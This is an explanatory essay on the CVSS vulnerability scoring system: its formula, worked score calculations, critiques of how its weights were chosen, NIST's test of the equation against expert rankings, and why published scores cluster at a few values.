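# Critiques of CVSS severity scoring and what they imply for AI vulnerability and incident scores

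## How a CVSS score is calculated

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public method for rating the severity of flaws in software, hardware or firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and a published formula converts the answers into a score. Software makers include the score in their security notices. Organisations with more flaws than they have time to fix use it to decide what to fix first, and some industry rules base deadlines or pass marks on it. Security groups and AI companies now propose similar scores for flaws in AI systems, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and harm that AI systems have caused.

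CVSS began as a US government project in 2003, when the National Infrastructure Advisory Council commissioned security experts from industry and universities to design a common scoring method (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*). The council published the result in 2004. A year later the work moved to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US-based non-profit association of teams that help organisations respond to computer break-ins. FIRST has owned and maintained CVSS since then. It released version 1.0 in 2005, 2.0 in 2007, 3.0 in 2015 and 3.1 in 2019. Version 4.0 later replaced the formula with a lookup method, so version 3.1 is a better example of how a score is calculated, because readers can redo its arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

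### Flaws, techniques and incidents

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could exploit. Suppose an attacker can take control of a computer by sending its file-sharing program an overlong file name. The flaw exists in particular versions of that program even if no attacker ever finds it, and the maker can remove it with a patch.

An attack technique is a method that works against many systems. In a cold boot attack, for example, someone with physical access to a computer recovers its disk encryption keys. The attack is not specific to one product, so no single patch can stop it, and how well it works depends on the machine and the attacker. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, is also a technique. The same jailbreak may work fully on one model, partly on another and not at all on a third.

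An incident is an event that has caused harm, such as a hospital losing its appointment system or a firm losing its customers' records. Once the harm is done, the ease of the attack no longer matters much. The useful questions are how much harm there was, who suffered it and whether it can be undone. An incident need not involve an attacker. An AI system can wrongly refuse people a benefit while running exactly as its makers built it. Most vulnerabilities never lead to an incident. According to the security company VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them (reported in Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

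A single break-in can involve a technique (a deceptive email gets a clerk to open an attachment), a vulnerability (a fault in the word processor that the attachment exploits) and an incident (the firm loses its records). CVSS rates only the vulnerability. The vulnerability's base score would be the same if the clerk had deleted the email.

### From a flaw to a published score

Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which includes a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2004-0230 identifies a flaw that lets an attacker disable a service with a specially crafted network packet. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, started the CVE list. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers and submit the records. According to the newsletter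 Resilient Cyber, a record is just an identifier with a description and some public references.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies the CVE list and adds severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST's analysts long aimed to add these to every record, and gave their own score even where the numbering authority had already supplied one. Since April 2026, they have given priority to records that meet set criteria and have stopped routinely rescoring those that a numbering authority has scored. NIST (2026) attributed the change to a 263 per cent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind.

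The number of CVEs published each year has kept growing. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), an article on the US cybersecurity agency's plans to reform the programme, reports that more than 67,000 had appeared by mid-September 2026 and gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. Cornelißen reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had already counted 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, and that VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching code with AI tools.

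FIRST's user guide lists some of the users of CVSS scores: the payment-card industry, whose security rules set a threshold at 4.0; NIST's Security Content Automation Protocol, a set of formats through which security tools exchange data; and the International Telecommunication Union, which has made CVSS an international standard.

### The eight base metrics

In CVSS, each question is called a metric. Eight of them, the base metrics, describe the flaw itself and determine the base score. The definitions and numbers below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

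| Metric | What the analyst decides | Permitted answers and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How near the attacker must get | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
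| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (no value of its own; it selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
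| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the system working | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

The exploitability metrics, which describe how easy an attack is, are Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction. The impact metrics are Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability.

Some of the answers cover more or less than their names suggest. "Network" applies even when the attacker must already be inside a company's internal network. "Adjacent" means the attacker must be on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" includes attacks in which someone far away tricks the victim into opening a malicious document, because the harmful step happens on the victim's own machine. Attack Complexity is High when, for instance, the attacker must time an action precisely to exploit a race condition, or intercept communication between two computers.

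Software often runs inside a boundary that another mechanism enforces, such as the sandbox around a web page or the separation between a virtual machine and its host. Scope is Changed if exploiting the flaw lets the attacker damage something beyond that boundary. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, so damage to the database leaves Scope Unchanged.

For the impact metrics, High normally means total loss, but a partial loss with direct and serious consequences also qualifies. For example, stealing only the administrator's password counts as a High loss of confidentiality. The analyst counts only what the attacker gains from the attack, so an attack that requires permission to read certain files and gives permission to change them affects Integrity but not Confidentiality.

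FIRST also sets assumptions so that analysts all picture the same attacker. Analysts assume the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well, including its usual defences. If the flaw works only in one configuration, they assume the target uses it. They score the reasonable worst-case impact across the places where people run the product. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds all the details, the NVD goes further and chooses the worst answer to every question, which gives a score of 10.0.

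Analysts record their answers in a vector string, a line of abbreviations separated by slashes. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the string, so that readers can see which answers produced the score. The eight metrics allow 2,592 different base strings.

### The formula

The calculation starts by combining the three kinds of loss into an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

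The formula has the same form as the one for the probability that at least one of three independent events happens. The inputs here are not probabilities, but each further loss still adds less than the one before. One High impact gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91.

The ISS then becomes the Impact, by a route that depends on Scope:

If Scope is Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS

If Scope is Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

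The fifteenth-power term usually has very little effect. With a single High impact, it subtracts less than a thousandth of a point. It matters only when the loss is nearly total, and with all three impacts at High it subtracts about 0.6 points.

Ease of attack is a plain product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score puts the two together. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise:

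If Scope is Unchanged: Base score = Roundup(the smaller of Impact + Exploitability and 10)

If Scope is Changed: Base score = Roundup(the smaller of 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) and 10)

Roundup moves any number up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1, while 4.00 stays at 4.0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas and rounding rule. Because computers store decimals imperfectly, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004 in JavaScript, which a naive program would round up to 0.4 instead of 0.3. FIRST therefore suggests multiplying by 100,000 and rounding in whole numbers.

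### A worked example

A flaw in a server program might let a stranger anywhere on the internet take over the machine with one message. The stranger needs no account, no luck and no help from a user, and once in can read, change or shut down everything the program controls, but nothing outside its security boundary. The vector string for this flaw starts with the version label, CVSS:3.1. The four exploitability answers come next (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N), then Scope (S:U) and finally the three impacts (C:H/I:H/A:H), with a slash between each part and the next.

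This is no exotic case. Mell and colleagues list it among the four most frequent strings in the NVD.

All three impacts are High, so

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 1 − 0.0852 = 0.9148

and, with Scope Unchanged,

Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

The exploitability answers are all the most severe available:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, below the ceiling of 10, and Roundup makes it 9.8.

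Now change one answer. Suppose the attack works only if somebody on the victim's side clicks a link. User Interaction goes from None to Required, its value falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

Impact stays at 5.87. The sum is 8.71 and the score is 8.8, one point lower. This variant is also among the four most common strings.

Other changes to the original example move the score by different amounts:

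| Change to the example | Impact | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| User Interaction Required | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| Attack Vector Local and Privileges Required Low | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| Integrity and Availability None | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Scope Changed | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10.0 |
| All four exploitability answers at their least severe | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 |

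The case with only Confidentiality at High is a real flaw, CVE-2023-30063, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* also uses as a worked example. With Scope Changed, multiplying the sum by 1.08 gives 10.73, which is capped at 10. In the bottom row, the attacker must physically touch the machine, have administrator rights, wait for favourable conditions and get a user to help, yet the flaw still scores 6.0 because of its impact. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

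### Severity bands

FIRST assigns a severity rating to each range of scores: None for 0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical for 9.0 and above. Publishers may give the number without the rating. But if an organisation ties its deadlines to the ratings, a single answer can matter a good deal. In the example, the click lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.8, which changed the rating from Critical to High.

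### Adjusting the score for time and place

The base score leaves out factors that change over time or differ between organisations. CVSS has two optional groups of metrics for these. The group for factors that change over time is called "temporal" in version 3.1 and "threat" in version 4.0.

There are three temporal metrics, and each is a multiplier. Exploit Code Maturity runs from 1, where reliable attack code is widely available, down to 0.91, where none exists. Remediation Level runs from 1, where there is no fix, to 0.95, where the vendor has issued an official one. Report Confidence runs from 1 for a confirmed flaw to 0.92 for one whose cause nobody is sure of. Suppose the server flaw from the worked example is confirmed and patched, and nobody has yet written code to exploit it:

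Temporal score = Roundup(9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1) = Roundup(8.47) = 8.5

No multiplier exceeds 1, so temporal metrics can only lower a score, and by at most about a fifth. Leaving a metric blank gives it a multiplier of 1, the same as the most severe answer. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 keeps this approach by setting threat and environmental values to the highest severity until someone supplies better information.

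Environmental metrics describe the organisation where the vulnerable product runs. Its staff can override any of the eight base answers to match their own set-up. They can also rate how much they depend on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating multiplies the corresponding impact value by 1.5, 1 or 0.5. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with administrator rights, so an attacker who seizes it can do anything. An organisation that runs the service with reduced rights may set all three impacts to Low. For the server flaw, this lowers the ISS to 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.525 and the Impact to 3.37. Adding the unchanged exploitability of 3.89 gives 7.26, which rounds up to a score of 7.3, compared with the base score of 9.8.

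Outsiders cannot supply these answers, and the NVD does not try to assess either optional group, so the number in a public notice is nearly always the base score alone. Even with every optional metric filled in, the score measures severity rather than risk. A measure of risk would also include how likely harm is to a particular organisation.

### Orders and distances

What a reader may do with a CVSS score depends on what kind of scale it belongs to. An ordinal scale gives an order and no distances. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: the runner in second place came in behind the winner and ahead of the runner in third, but the winner may have been ahead by a hair and the third runner a minute behind. An interval scale has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 25, so it makes sense to subtract one day's temperature from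 another's or to average a week of them. (It still makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water.)

The possible answers to each CVSS metric are ranked. Few people would dispute that a flaw open to the whole internet is easier to reach than one that requires touching the machine (Physical), with Adjacent and Local in between. The formula then assigns each answer a number, which also sets how far apart the answers are. Local is 0.07 below Adjacent, and Physical is 0.35 below Local, a gap five times as wide.

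FIRST describes the final score as severity relative to other vulnerabilities, and the formula as an approximation to a ranking of all possible combinations of answers. On that description, a 9.8 is worse than an 8.8, and an 8.8 is worse than a 7.8, but the two differences in severity need not be equal.

The difference between an ordinal and an interval scale matters when people do arithmetic with the scores. Suppose one department has two open vulnerabilities, scored 9.8 and 2.0, and another has two scored 6.0 each. The averages are 5.9 and 6.0, so the second department looks slightly worse off. Changing the 9.8 to 20 keeps the vulnerabilities in the same order, but the averages become 11 and 6, and the first department looks much worse off. On an interval scale that change would be invalid, and the original comparison would stand. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so both sets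 of numbers are equally valid and the averages can't show which department is in more trouble.

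## Where the weights come from

The CVSS formula assigns numbers to an analyst's answers and does the same kind of arithmetic on them that people do when they average finished scores. For example, it multiplies 0.85 for a network attack by 0.62 for required user interaction. Critics have long asked why FIRST chose these values and whether multiplying them means anything.

### The charge that the formula is arbitrary

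The best-placed critics come from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that includes the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team. Five SEI researchers, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, published *Towards Improving CVSS* in 2018 and *Time to Change the CVSS?* in 2021. One of them, Art Manion, also belonged to the CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG), the FIRST working group that maintains the system. The researchers' argument has four premises, which are easier to judge separately.

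It begins with the answers, which are ordinal labels. FIRST does not dispute this.

The specification then replaces each label with a number without explaining the choice of number. According to Mell and colleagues' summary, the 2021 SEI article also objects that the numbers create relations between unrelated metrics. For example, in the table of values, with Scope Unchanged, moving from Network to Adjacent, from no privileges to Low privileges, or from no user interaction to Required lowers a value from 0.85 to 0.62 each time. The formula therefore treats being confined to the local network, needing an ordinary account and needing a victim to click as equal obstacles, each of which cuts Exploitability by 27 per cent.

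The formula then multiplies and adds these numbers. The SEI paper compares this to adding "fastest" to "fastest", which is meaningless even if "fastest" is written as 1.

Even if FIRST only wants a ranking from the formula, the spacing of the inputs matters because it can change that ranking. For example, consider two flaws that both give an attacker full control. One needs only local access and scores 8.4. The other works over a network but needs a low-privilege account and a click, and scores 8.0. If the value for Local were lowered from 0.55 to 0.40, the labels would stay in the same order, with Local still between Adjacent and Physical. But the local flaw would drop to 7.8, below the network flaw, which would stay at 8.0.

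The remaining premise is that nothing outside the formula supports the constants. The 2018 paper calls the scoring algorithm unjustified both formally and empirically. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion, who had watched the process from inside, conceded that the SIG had kept poor records: "We didn't even write it down that well internally." The two sides agree that outcome data has been lacking. When Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) announced a draft study defending the equation, they wrote that ground truth for CVSS "has not been available" and asked readers to suggest data that might provide it.

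Howland's *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* makes a broader attack, arguing that the formula lacks a justification, the specification contradicts itself, and scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. Howland concludes that CVSS cannot measure severity, let alone risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Case Against CVSS* similarly argues that nobody ever checked the scores against real measures of severity. The SEI paper does not go as far as Howland on the formula. It asks FIRST to justify or replace it, and directs much of its criticism at users who treat the score as a measure of risk.

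The first three premises do not discredit the formula by themselves, so the dispute is about the fourth. Teachers turn "good" and "excellent" into marks and add them up, and the totals can be useful if they agree with something else people care about, such as how pupils do the following year. The first three premises establish only that the labels do not determine the numbers, which therefore need some other justification.

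### How version 2 got its constants

FIRST once published a working record of the 2007 formula, *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007), which reproduces the rules, the successive drafts and some of the correspondence behind it. Version 3 changed the constants but kept the general shape, so the record still explains much of the later formula.

The SIG started with verbal rules about which combinations of answers should outrank others, and gave a reason for each. A flaw that causes one complete loss should outrank a flaw that causes only partial losses, unless the partial losses affect confidentiality, integrity and availability together, which usually means the attacker has gained an ordinary user's access. Confidentiality and integrity should count somewhat more than availability, because a victim cannot take back stolen data but can usually restart a stopped service.

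James Yen, a statistician at NIST, then looked for an equation to match a list of target impact scores. Yen used the product form that remains in version 3.1 as the Impact Sub-Score (ISS), and found by trial and error that values of 0.275 for a partial loss and 0.66 for a complete loss came close to the targets.

| Losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Target score | Score from Yen's equation |
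|---|---|---|
| Three complete | 10 | 10 |
| Two complete, one partial | 9.5 | 9.54 |
| Two complete | 9 | 9.21 |
| One complete, two partial | 8.5 | 8.55 |
| One complete, one partial | 8 | 7.84 |
| One complete | 7 | 6.87 |
| Three partial | 6.3–6.9 | 6.44 |
| Two partial | 5 | 4.94 |
| One partial | 3 | 2.86 |

Yen thought the scores of 9.21 and 9.54 were still too close together, but spreading them out would have pushed more common scores closer together.

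The value 0.66 was derived as a number that brings this equation's results close to a column of desired scores. Those scores are mostly round numbers, and they reflect what the group thought the results should be.

The balance between impact and ease of attack came about more haphazardly. In version 1, the impact part of the score could vary over 10 points and the access part over 7.48, so other constants produced their shares of about 57 and 43 per cent. For version 2, the SIG approved simple weights of 0.6 and 0.4 because they roughly matched version 1. A later draft weighted the two parts equally, but the next draft restored the earlier weights. Version 3.1 has about the same 60 to 40 ratio, since the largest possible Impact with Scope Unchanged is 5.87 and the largest Exploitability is 3.89. The specification does not state whether this was intentional.

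The drafts did not always follow the agreed rules. Under one rule, availability should count for less than confidentiality and integrity, but every draft gives all three the same values, as does version 3.1. Under another, the attacker's location should matter less than even a moderate increase in attack complexity, because so much malware already runs on the victim's machine. The first draft was consistent with this rule. For an otherwise easy attack, requiring local access lowered the ease-of-attack part of the score by about 4 per cent. By the last draft, it lowered that part by 60 per cent, while a moderate increase in complexity lowered it by 14 per cent. Reid and colleagues print the new values without explaining the reversal.

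The history therefore weakens the charge that nobody derived the weights, but it also shows that the constants gradually departed from the reasons the group had given. It mentions one comparison with real events, in which the SIG rescored old vulnerabilities whose significance had since become clear and compared the new scores with their impact. It gives no figures from that exercise.

### Fitting version 3 to expert labels

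The SIG used a more systematic procedure for version 3, described by Mell and colleagues. In 2014 and 2015, members picked a set of real vulnerabilities, wrote a vector string for each, and labelled each string Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical according to how severe they judged it to be. Each label had a target range of scores, so a flaw marked High was supposed to score between 7.0 and 8.9. The SIG then hired mathematicians from Deloitte & Touche to find an equation that put each labelled string in its range. Afterwards, members checked whether the scores for some other vector strings were sensible.

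*Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017), a set of slides, describes the method in one line: "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit."

If the mathematicians adjusted the constants together until the sample flaws landed in the right ranges, then they chose 0.62 only to help the whole equation give acceptable scores, not to measure how hard it is to attack from the local network. Critics are right that nobody can justify 0.62 on its own, but on this account the designers were not trying to give each constant its own justification.

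The fit was loose, however. A flaw marked High could score anywhere from 7.0 to 8.9 and fit equally well, so the labels barely constrained the digit after the decimal point. The middle labels were looser still. The experts had used five labels but there were only four score ranges, so the SIG let the contractors place a MedHigh flaw in either Medium or High, anywhere from 4.0 to 8.9.

Even so, no equation the SIG tried met all the targets. Changing a constant to correct one flaw's score pushed other scores out of their target ranges. The SIG settled for an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5, so any flaw in the sample could score up to half a point outside its range. A flaw marked High that scored 9.3 would have a deviation of 0.4, because the High range ends at 8.9, and one that scored 7.1 would have a deviation of zero.

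The half-point is the worst-case distance from a range, and it gives no information about the accuracy of a score inside its range. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) took it as an error margin around every score, and reasoned that an 8.9 is about 60 per cent High and 40 per cent Critical. Mell and colleagues, who now include Spring, expressly rule out that reading.

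FIRST has not published the sample of vulnerabilities or the labels. Outsiders know the SIG's method but cannot repeat the work or tell whether a different group of experts would have produced different constants.

### NIST's test of the equation

Mell and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a repeatable experiment. They tested whether the finished equation agrees with its maintainers' opinions.

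Twelve members of the SIG, all of whom co-wrote the study, served as judges. They included staff of Cisco, Microsoft, Dell, Juniper and NIST, as well as Spring, the first-named author of the SEI critiques. They compared vector strings rather than real vulnerabilities, using the 66 that the NVD had assigned most often by January 2021. These were under 3 per cent of the strings with a score above zero, but they covered 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the database.

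A program showed each judge two strings at a time. The judge decided whether the first was much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the second, and the program used the answers to insert each new string into a growing ranking. The researchers told the judges to rely on their own opinion and ignore existing CVSS scores. The task took three and a half hours on average, though one judge finished in 43 minutes and another took eight hours.

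On average, two judges gave different answers on 22.5 per cent of the pairs of strings and put the strings in opposite orders on 14.4 per cent. One judge had mistakenly rated the worst flaws as the mildest, and the researchers reversed those answers after checking. The judge who took 43 minutes offered to try again, and the second attempt differed from the first on 27.9 per cent of pairs. This suggests that even one person's judgments may be unstable, although this judge was the hastiest of the twelve.

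To get a single order, the researchers held a vote on every pair of strings. They replaced each pair of opposing votes, one for "more severe" and one for "less severe", with a single vote for "equal", because they reasoned that strings the experts disagree about are probably close in severity. The program then built the combined order starting from the best-supported decisions and dropped any weaker decision that contradicted those already included, 130 of 2,145 in total. The resulting order had 16 levels, each containing between one and twelve strings.

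Because the experts' ladder has no scores on it, the researchers calculated how far the CVSS scores would have to move to fit it. Suppose CVSS gives three flaws 9.8, 8.8 and 7.5. If the experts put them in that order, without calling any gap large, the distance is zero. If the experts consider the first two equal, those two must share a score, and each moves half a point to the midpoint of 9.3.

| Measure | Result with all twelve judges |
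|---|---|
| Average distance a score had to move | 0.13 points |
| Largest distance any score had to move | 0.40 points |
| Acceptable deviation, recalculated | 0.20 points |

The average and the largest distance come from two different adjusted sets of scores, each chosen to minimize that figure. If one set is used for both, the average is 0.17 and the largest distance is still 0.40. Only one of the 66 strings changed severity band. It describes a flaw that gives full control to an attacker on the local network who already has administrator rights. Its CVSS score is 6.8 (Medium), and its adjusted score was 7.2 (High).

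Mell and colleagues repeated the calculation twelve times, leaving out a different judge each time. The average distance hardly changed, which suggests that no single judge had much influence on it. But any two of these eleven-member panels had ten judges in common, so the repeated calculations give little idea of what twelve other people would have decided.

The researchers concluded that the equation closely, though imperfectly, represents the maintainers' opinion, and that the security community may use it as an opaque box. They agreed with the critics on nearly everything else, including that arithmetic on ordinal answers is invalid in most cases, that the SIG's process for creating the formula was opaque, and that nobody has justified the formula's particular form. They argue that these problems don't matter as long as people use the scores only to rank flaws and the ranking is correct.

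The defence is sound for what the experiment covered. It answers the example of the local flaw and the network flaw that changed places, because a badly chosen value for Local would have put strings in an order the judges rejected. The experiment is much weaker evidence about spacing. The adjusted scores start from CVSS's own scores and move only as far as the ladder requires, so if the judges thought 9.8 and 8.8 should be further apart, the test would detect this only where they had answered "much more severe". The test is also weak evidence about the bands, because no judge called any string Medium or High, and the scores that kept 65 strings in their bands were derived from CVSS itself.

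No judge looked at 2,430 of the strings. These strings are rare in the database, but the equation exists to score combinations that nobody has rated by hand, and neither FIRST nor NIST has formally tested how well it does so.

### Agreement with experts and agreement with harm

Suppose a bank writes an equation that ranks loan applicants almost exactly as its twelve senior loan officers would. The bank can now get the officers' opinion without asking them, and junior staff will give consistent answers. To learn whether the top-ranked applicants repay their loans, the bank still has to look at repayments. If the officers share a prejudice, the equation will reproduce it, and will do so more faithfully the better it fits their rankings.

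The NIST study gives good grounds for reading a base score as a summary of what a group of experienced people think about a type of flaw. The score tracks harm only if the group's opinion is also right, and the study has no data on breaches, losses or repair costs to check that.

It is also doubtful that the judges were independent of the equation, because all of them belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. The researchers asked them to disregard its scores, but someone who has seen thousands of remote takeovers scored 9.8 may have come to think of them as that severe. If so, some of the judges' agreement with the equation would come from their exposure to CVSS scores, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from how well the equation captures expert judgment.

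The judges also compared strings, so they saw only what the eight metrics record. If CVSS leaves out something that matters a great deal in practice, such as how many machines run the software, the judges could not consider it and the test could not detect the omission.

Expert opinion still has value when nothing better exists. The SIG's members have seen what flaws do to their own companies' products and customers, and their pooled judgment is likely to be better than one analyst's hunch. In the NIST study, the measured distances shrank as the researchers added judges, which fits the idea that pooling removes individual mistakes. Another defence of CVSS hardly depends on the weights. The practitioners in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* value it as the best common way to tell each other how severe a flaw is, and it can serve that purpose tolerably well even if its scores are a little off.

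### Stipulated, elicited and estimated weights

The weights in a scoring system can come from at least three places, and different evidence counts against each. A contributor to Energy Central, a site for the power industry, argues that even a reader who knows every weight in a risk score has no way to determine what the weights should be. If that were true, every scoring system would be equally arbitrary, and it would be unfair to single out CVSS.

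A designer can stipulate the weights. Manion's slides reproduce an example from David LeBlanc of Microsoft, who in 2007 described a way to turn DREAD, a set of ratings for software threats, into a severity from 1 to 5. It starts with the damage rating and adds 2 points if the ratings for reliability and affected users sum to more than 4, or 1 point if they sum to more than 3. LeBlanc warned readers not to apply this or any other system without thinking about it. The rule is not meant to match anything, so no observation could show that adding 2 is a mistake. People can only accept or reject it as a policy. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in CVSS version 2 are close to being stipulated in this way.

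Weights can also come from experts, who judge whole cases so that designers can find numbers that reproduce their judgments. Yen's values for version 2 and the constants of version 3 were derived this way. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a variant in which expert comparisons rank groups of vectors. People can test elicited weights by checking whether the equation matches the judgments, whether the experts are consistent with each other and with themselves, and whether a second panel agrees with the first. The NIST study checked the first two and found that the equation matched closely and the experts were moderately consistent.

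Finally, an analyst can estimate weights from outcomes. The analyst takes a record of many flaws and what happened afterwards, then looks for the weights that best predict those outcomes, preferably on flaws left out of the calculation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses this method to predict the probability that a flaw will be exploited. Estimated weights have the clearest test because their predictions can be compared with what happens.

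The data are hard to get. If attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities, as VulnCheck reports, then about 140 in every 10,000 are exploited. Spread over the 66 most common vector strings, that is roughly two each. A statistical model can pool flaws that share an answer, so it needs fewer cases than this suggests, but for severity it would also need data on how much damage each attack did, which victims often keep private. Spring and his SEI colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019 for avoiding numbers altogether. They thought numbers become useful once data exist and the people concerned agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management met neither condition. They did leave room for numbers later, since CERT/CC's *Representing Information* sets the goal of avoiding only "(unjustified)" shifts from qualitative answers to calculation.

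Better data would settle only some of the weights in CVSS. Researchers could measure how much a required click reduces attackers' success by counting successes with and without it, and they might find that the 27 per cent reduction CVSS applies is far too large or far too small. But how bad a leak of records is compared with a day's outage depends partly on what the victim values, so data alone can't settle those weights for everyone.

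Manion's complaint that one equation cannot fit all users is about this second kind of weight. His example in the TechTarget interview is a safety-critical system embedded in a machine, whose owner would much rather lose information than have the machine stop. The base score does not reflect that preference. An easy remote attack that only steals data and one that only stops the system both get 7.5. Users can change this with the environmental metrics, although Manion says they cannot. If the owner rates availability as High and confidentiality as Low, the score for stopping the system rises to 9.3 and the score for data theft falls to 5.7.

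## Why scores bunch at a few values

In January 2021, at least 13 per cent of the flaws the NVD had rated under CVSS version 3.1 had a base score of exactly 7.5. If the scores had been spread evenly, about 1 per cent would have had that score. This bunching of many different cases at a few values is called score clustering.

Scores can bunch for three reasons. First, the metrics may offer too few answers to tell flaws apart. Second, the formula may turn different answers into the same or nearly the same number. Third, the flaws may be similar, or may seem similar because analysts assume the worst about all of them. A better formula would fix only the second problem.

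### Where published scores fall

Mell and colleagues counted how many of the NVD's 73,446 version 3.1 records had each of the most common vector strings. Applying the CVSS formula to those strings gives the totals below. These are minimums because some rarer strings produce the same scores.

| Base score | Records | Share | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 9,979 | 13.6% | Remote takeover with no account and no click |
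| 7.5 | 9,599 | 13.1% | Easy remote attack that causes one total loss |
| 7.8 | 8,356 | 11.4% | Takeover by a local user or through a malicious file |
| 8.8 | 7,909 | 10.8% | Remote takeover that needs a click or an ordinary account |
| 6.1 | 5,572 | 7.6% | Limited leak and tampering across a security boundary, after a click |

These five scores cover at least 56 per cent of the records. Adding 6.5 and 5.5 brings the share to more than two thirds.

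Scores also bunched before version 3. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2007 that under the version 1 formulas vulnerabilities "tend to group together in a few places", and the SIG wanted version 2 to spread them out. Scarfone and Mell (2009), who had both worked on version 2, scored a large set of recent flaws under both versions. They found that the changes met their goals, although some complicated the scoring while hardly affecting the scores. The changes also had unintended effects on organisations that decided what to fix mainly by CVSS score. A study by Gallon, summarised in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), found that most flaws published between 1999 and 2009 had Medium scores under version 2, which made them hard to prioritise.

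The NVD's own scores now cover only a small share of new records. A chart on Dror Poleg's website *Old/New* puts that share at about an eighth by mid-2026, down from over 90 per cent in early 2024. The share of rated records marked High or Critical stayed near half. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST now selects the riskiest flaws for analysis, so the recent scores are also a skewed sample.

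Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset updated on 5 December 2026, covers more records because it starts from the scores that numbering authorities supply. It mixes CVSS versions, using the 4.0 score where a record has one. Of the 15,730 scored records from November 2026, 9 per cent are Critical, 42 per cent High, 44 per cent Medium and only 5 per cent Low, although the Low band covers almost two fifths of the scale. The combined share of High and Critical ranged from 42 to 61 per cent over the preceding year.

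### More strings than scores

Scores run from 0.0 to 10.0 in tenths, which makes 101 values, but Gueye and Mell (2021) noticed in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* that the formula cannot produce all of them. For example, the lowest score above zero is 1.6, and no string gives 9.7. Of the 2,592 possible base strings, 96 describe a flaw with no impact and score 0. The other 2,496 share at most 84 scores, an average of about 30 strings per score.

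Many of these strings tie even before rounding. Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability all use the same three values, so the score depends on the number and severity of the losses, not on which of the three is affected. Their 27 combinations give only ten different impact sub-scores. A local-network attack, an ordinary account and a required click also have the same value as each other when Scope is Unchanged, which reduces the 48 combinations of exploitability answers to 34 products. The 1,248 strings with some impact and Unchanged Scope therefore produce at most 306 different sums.

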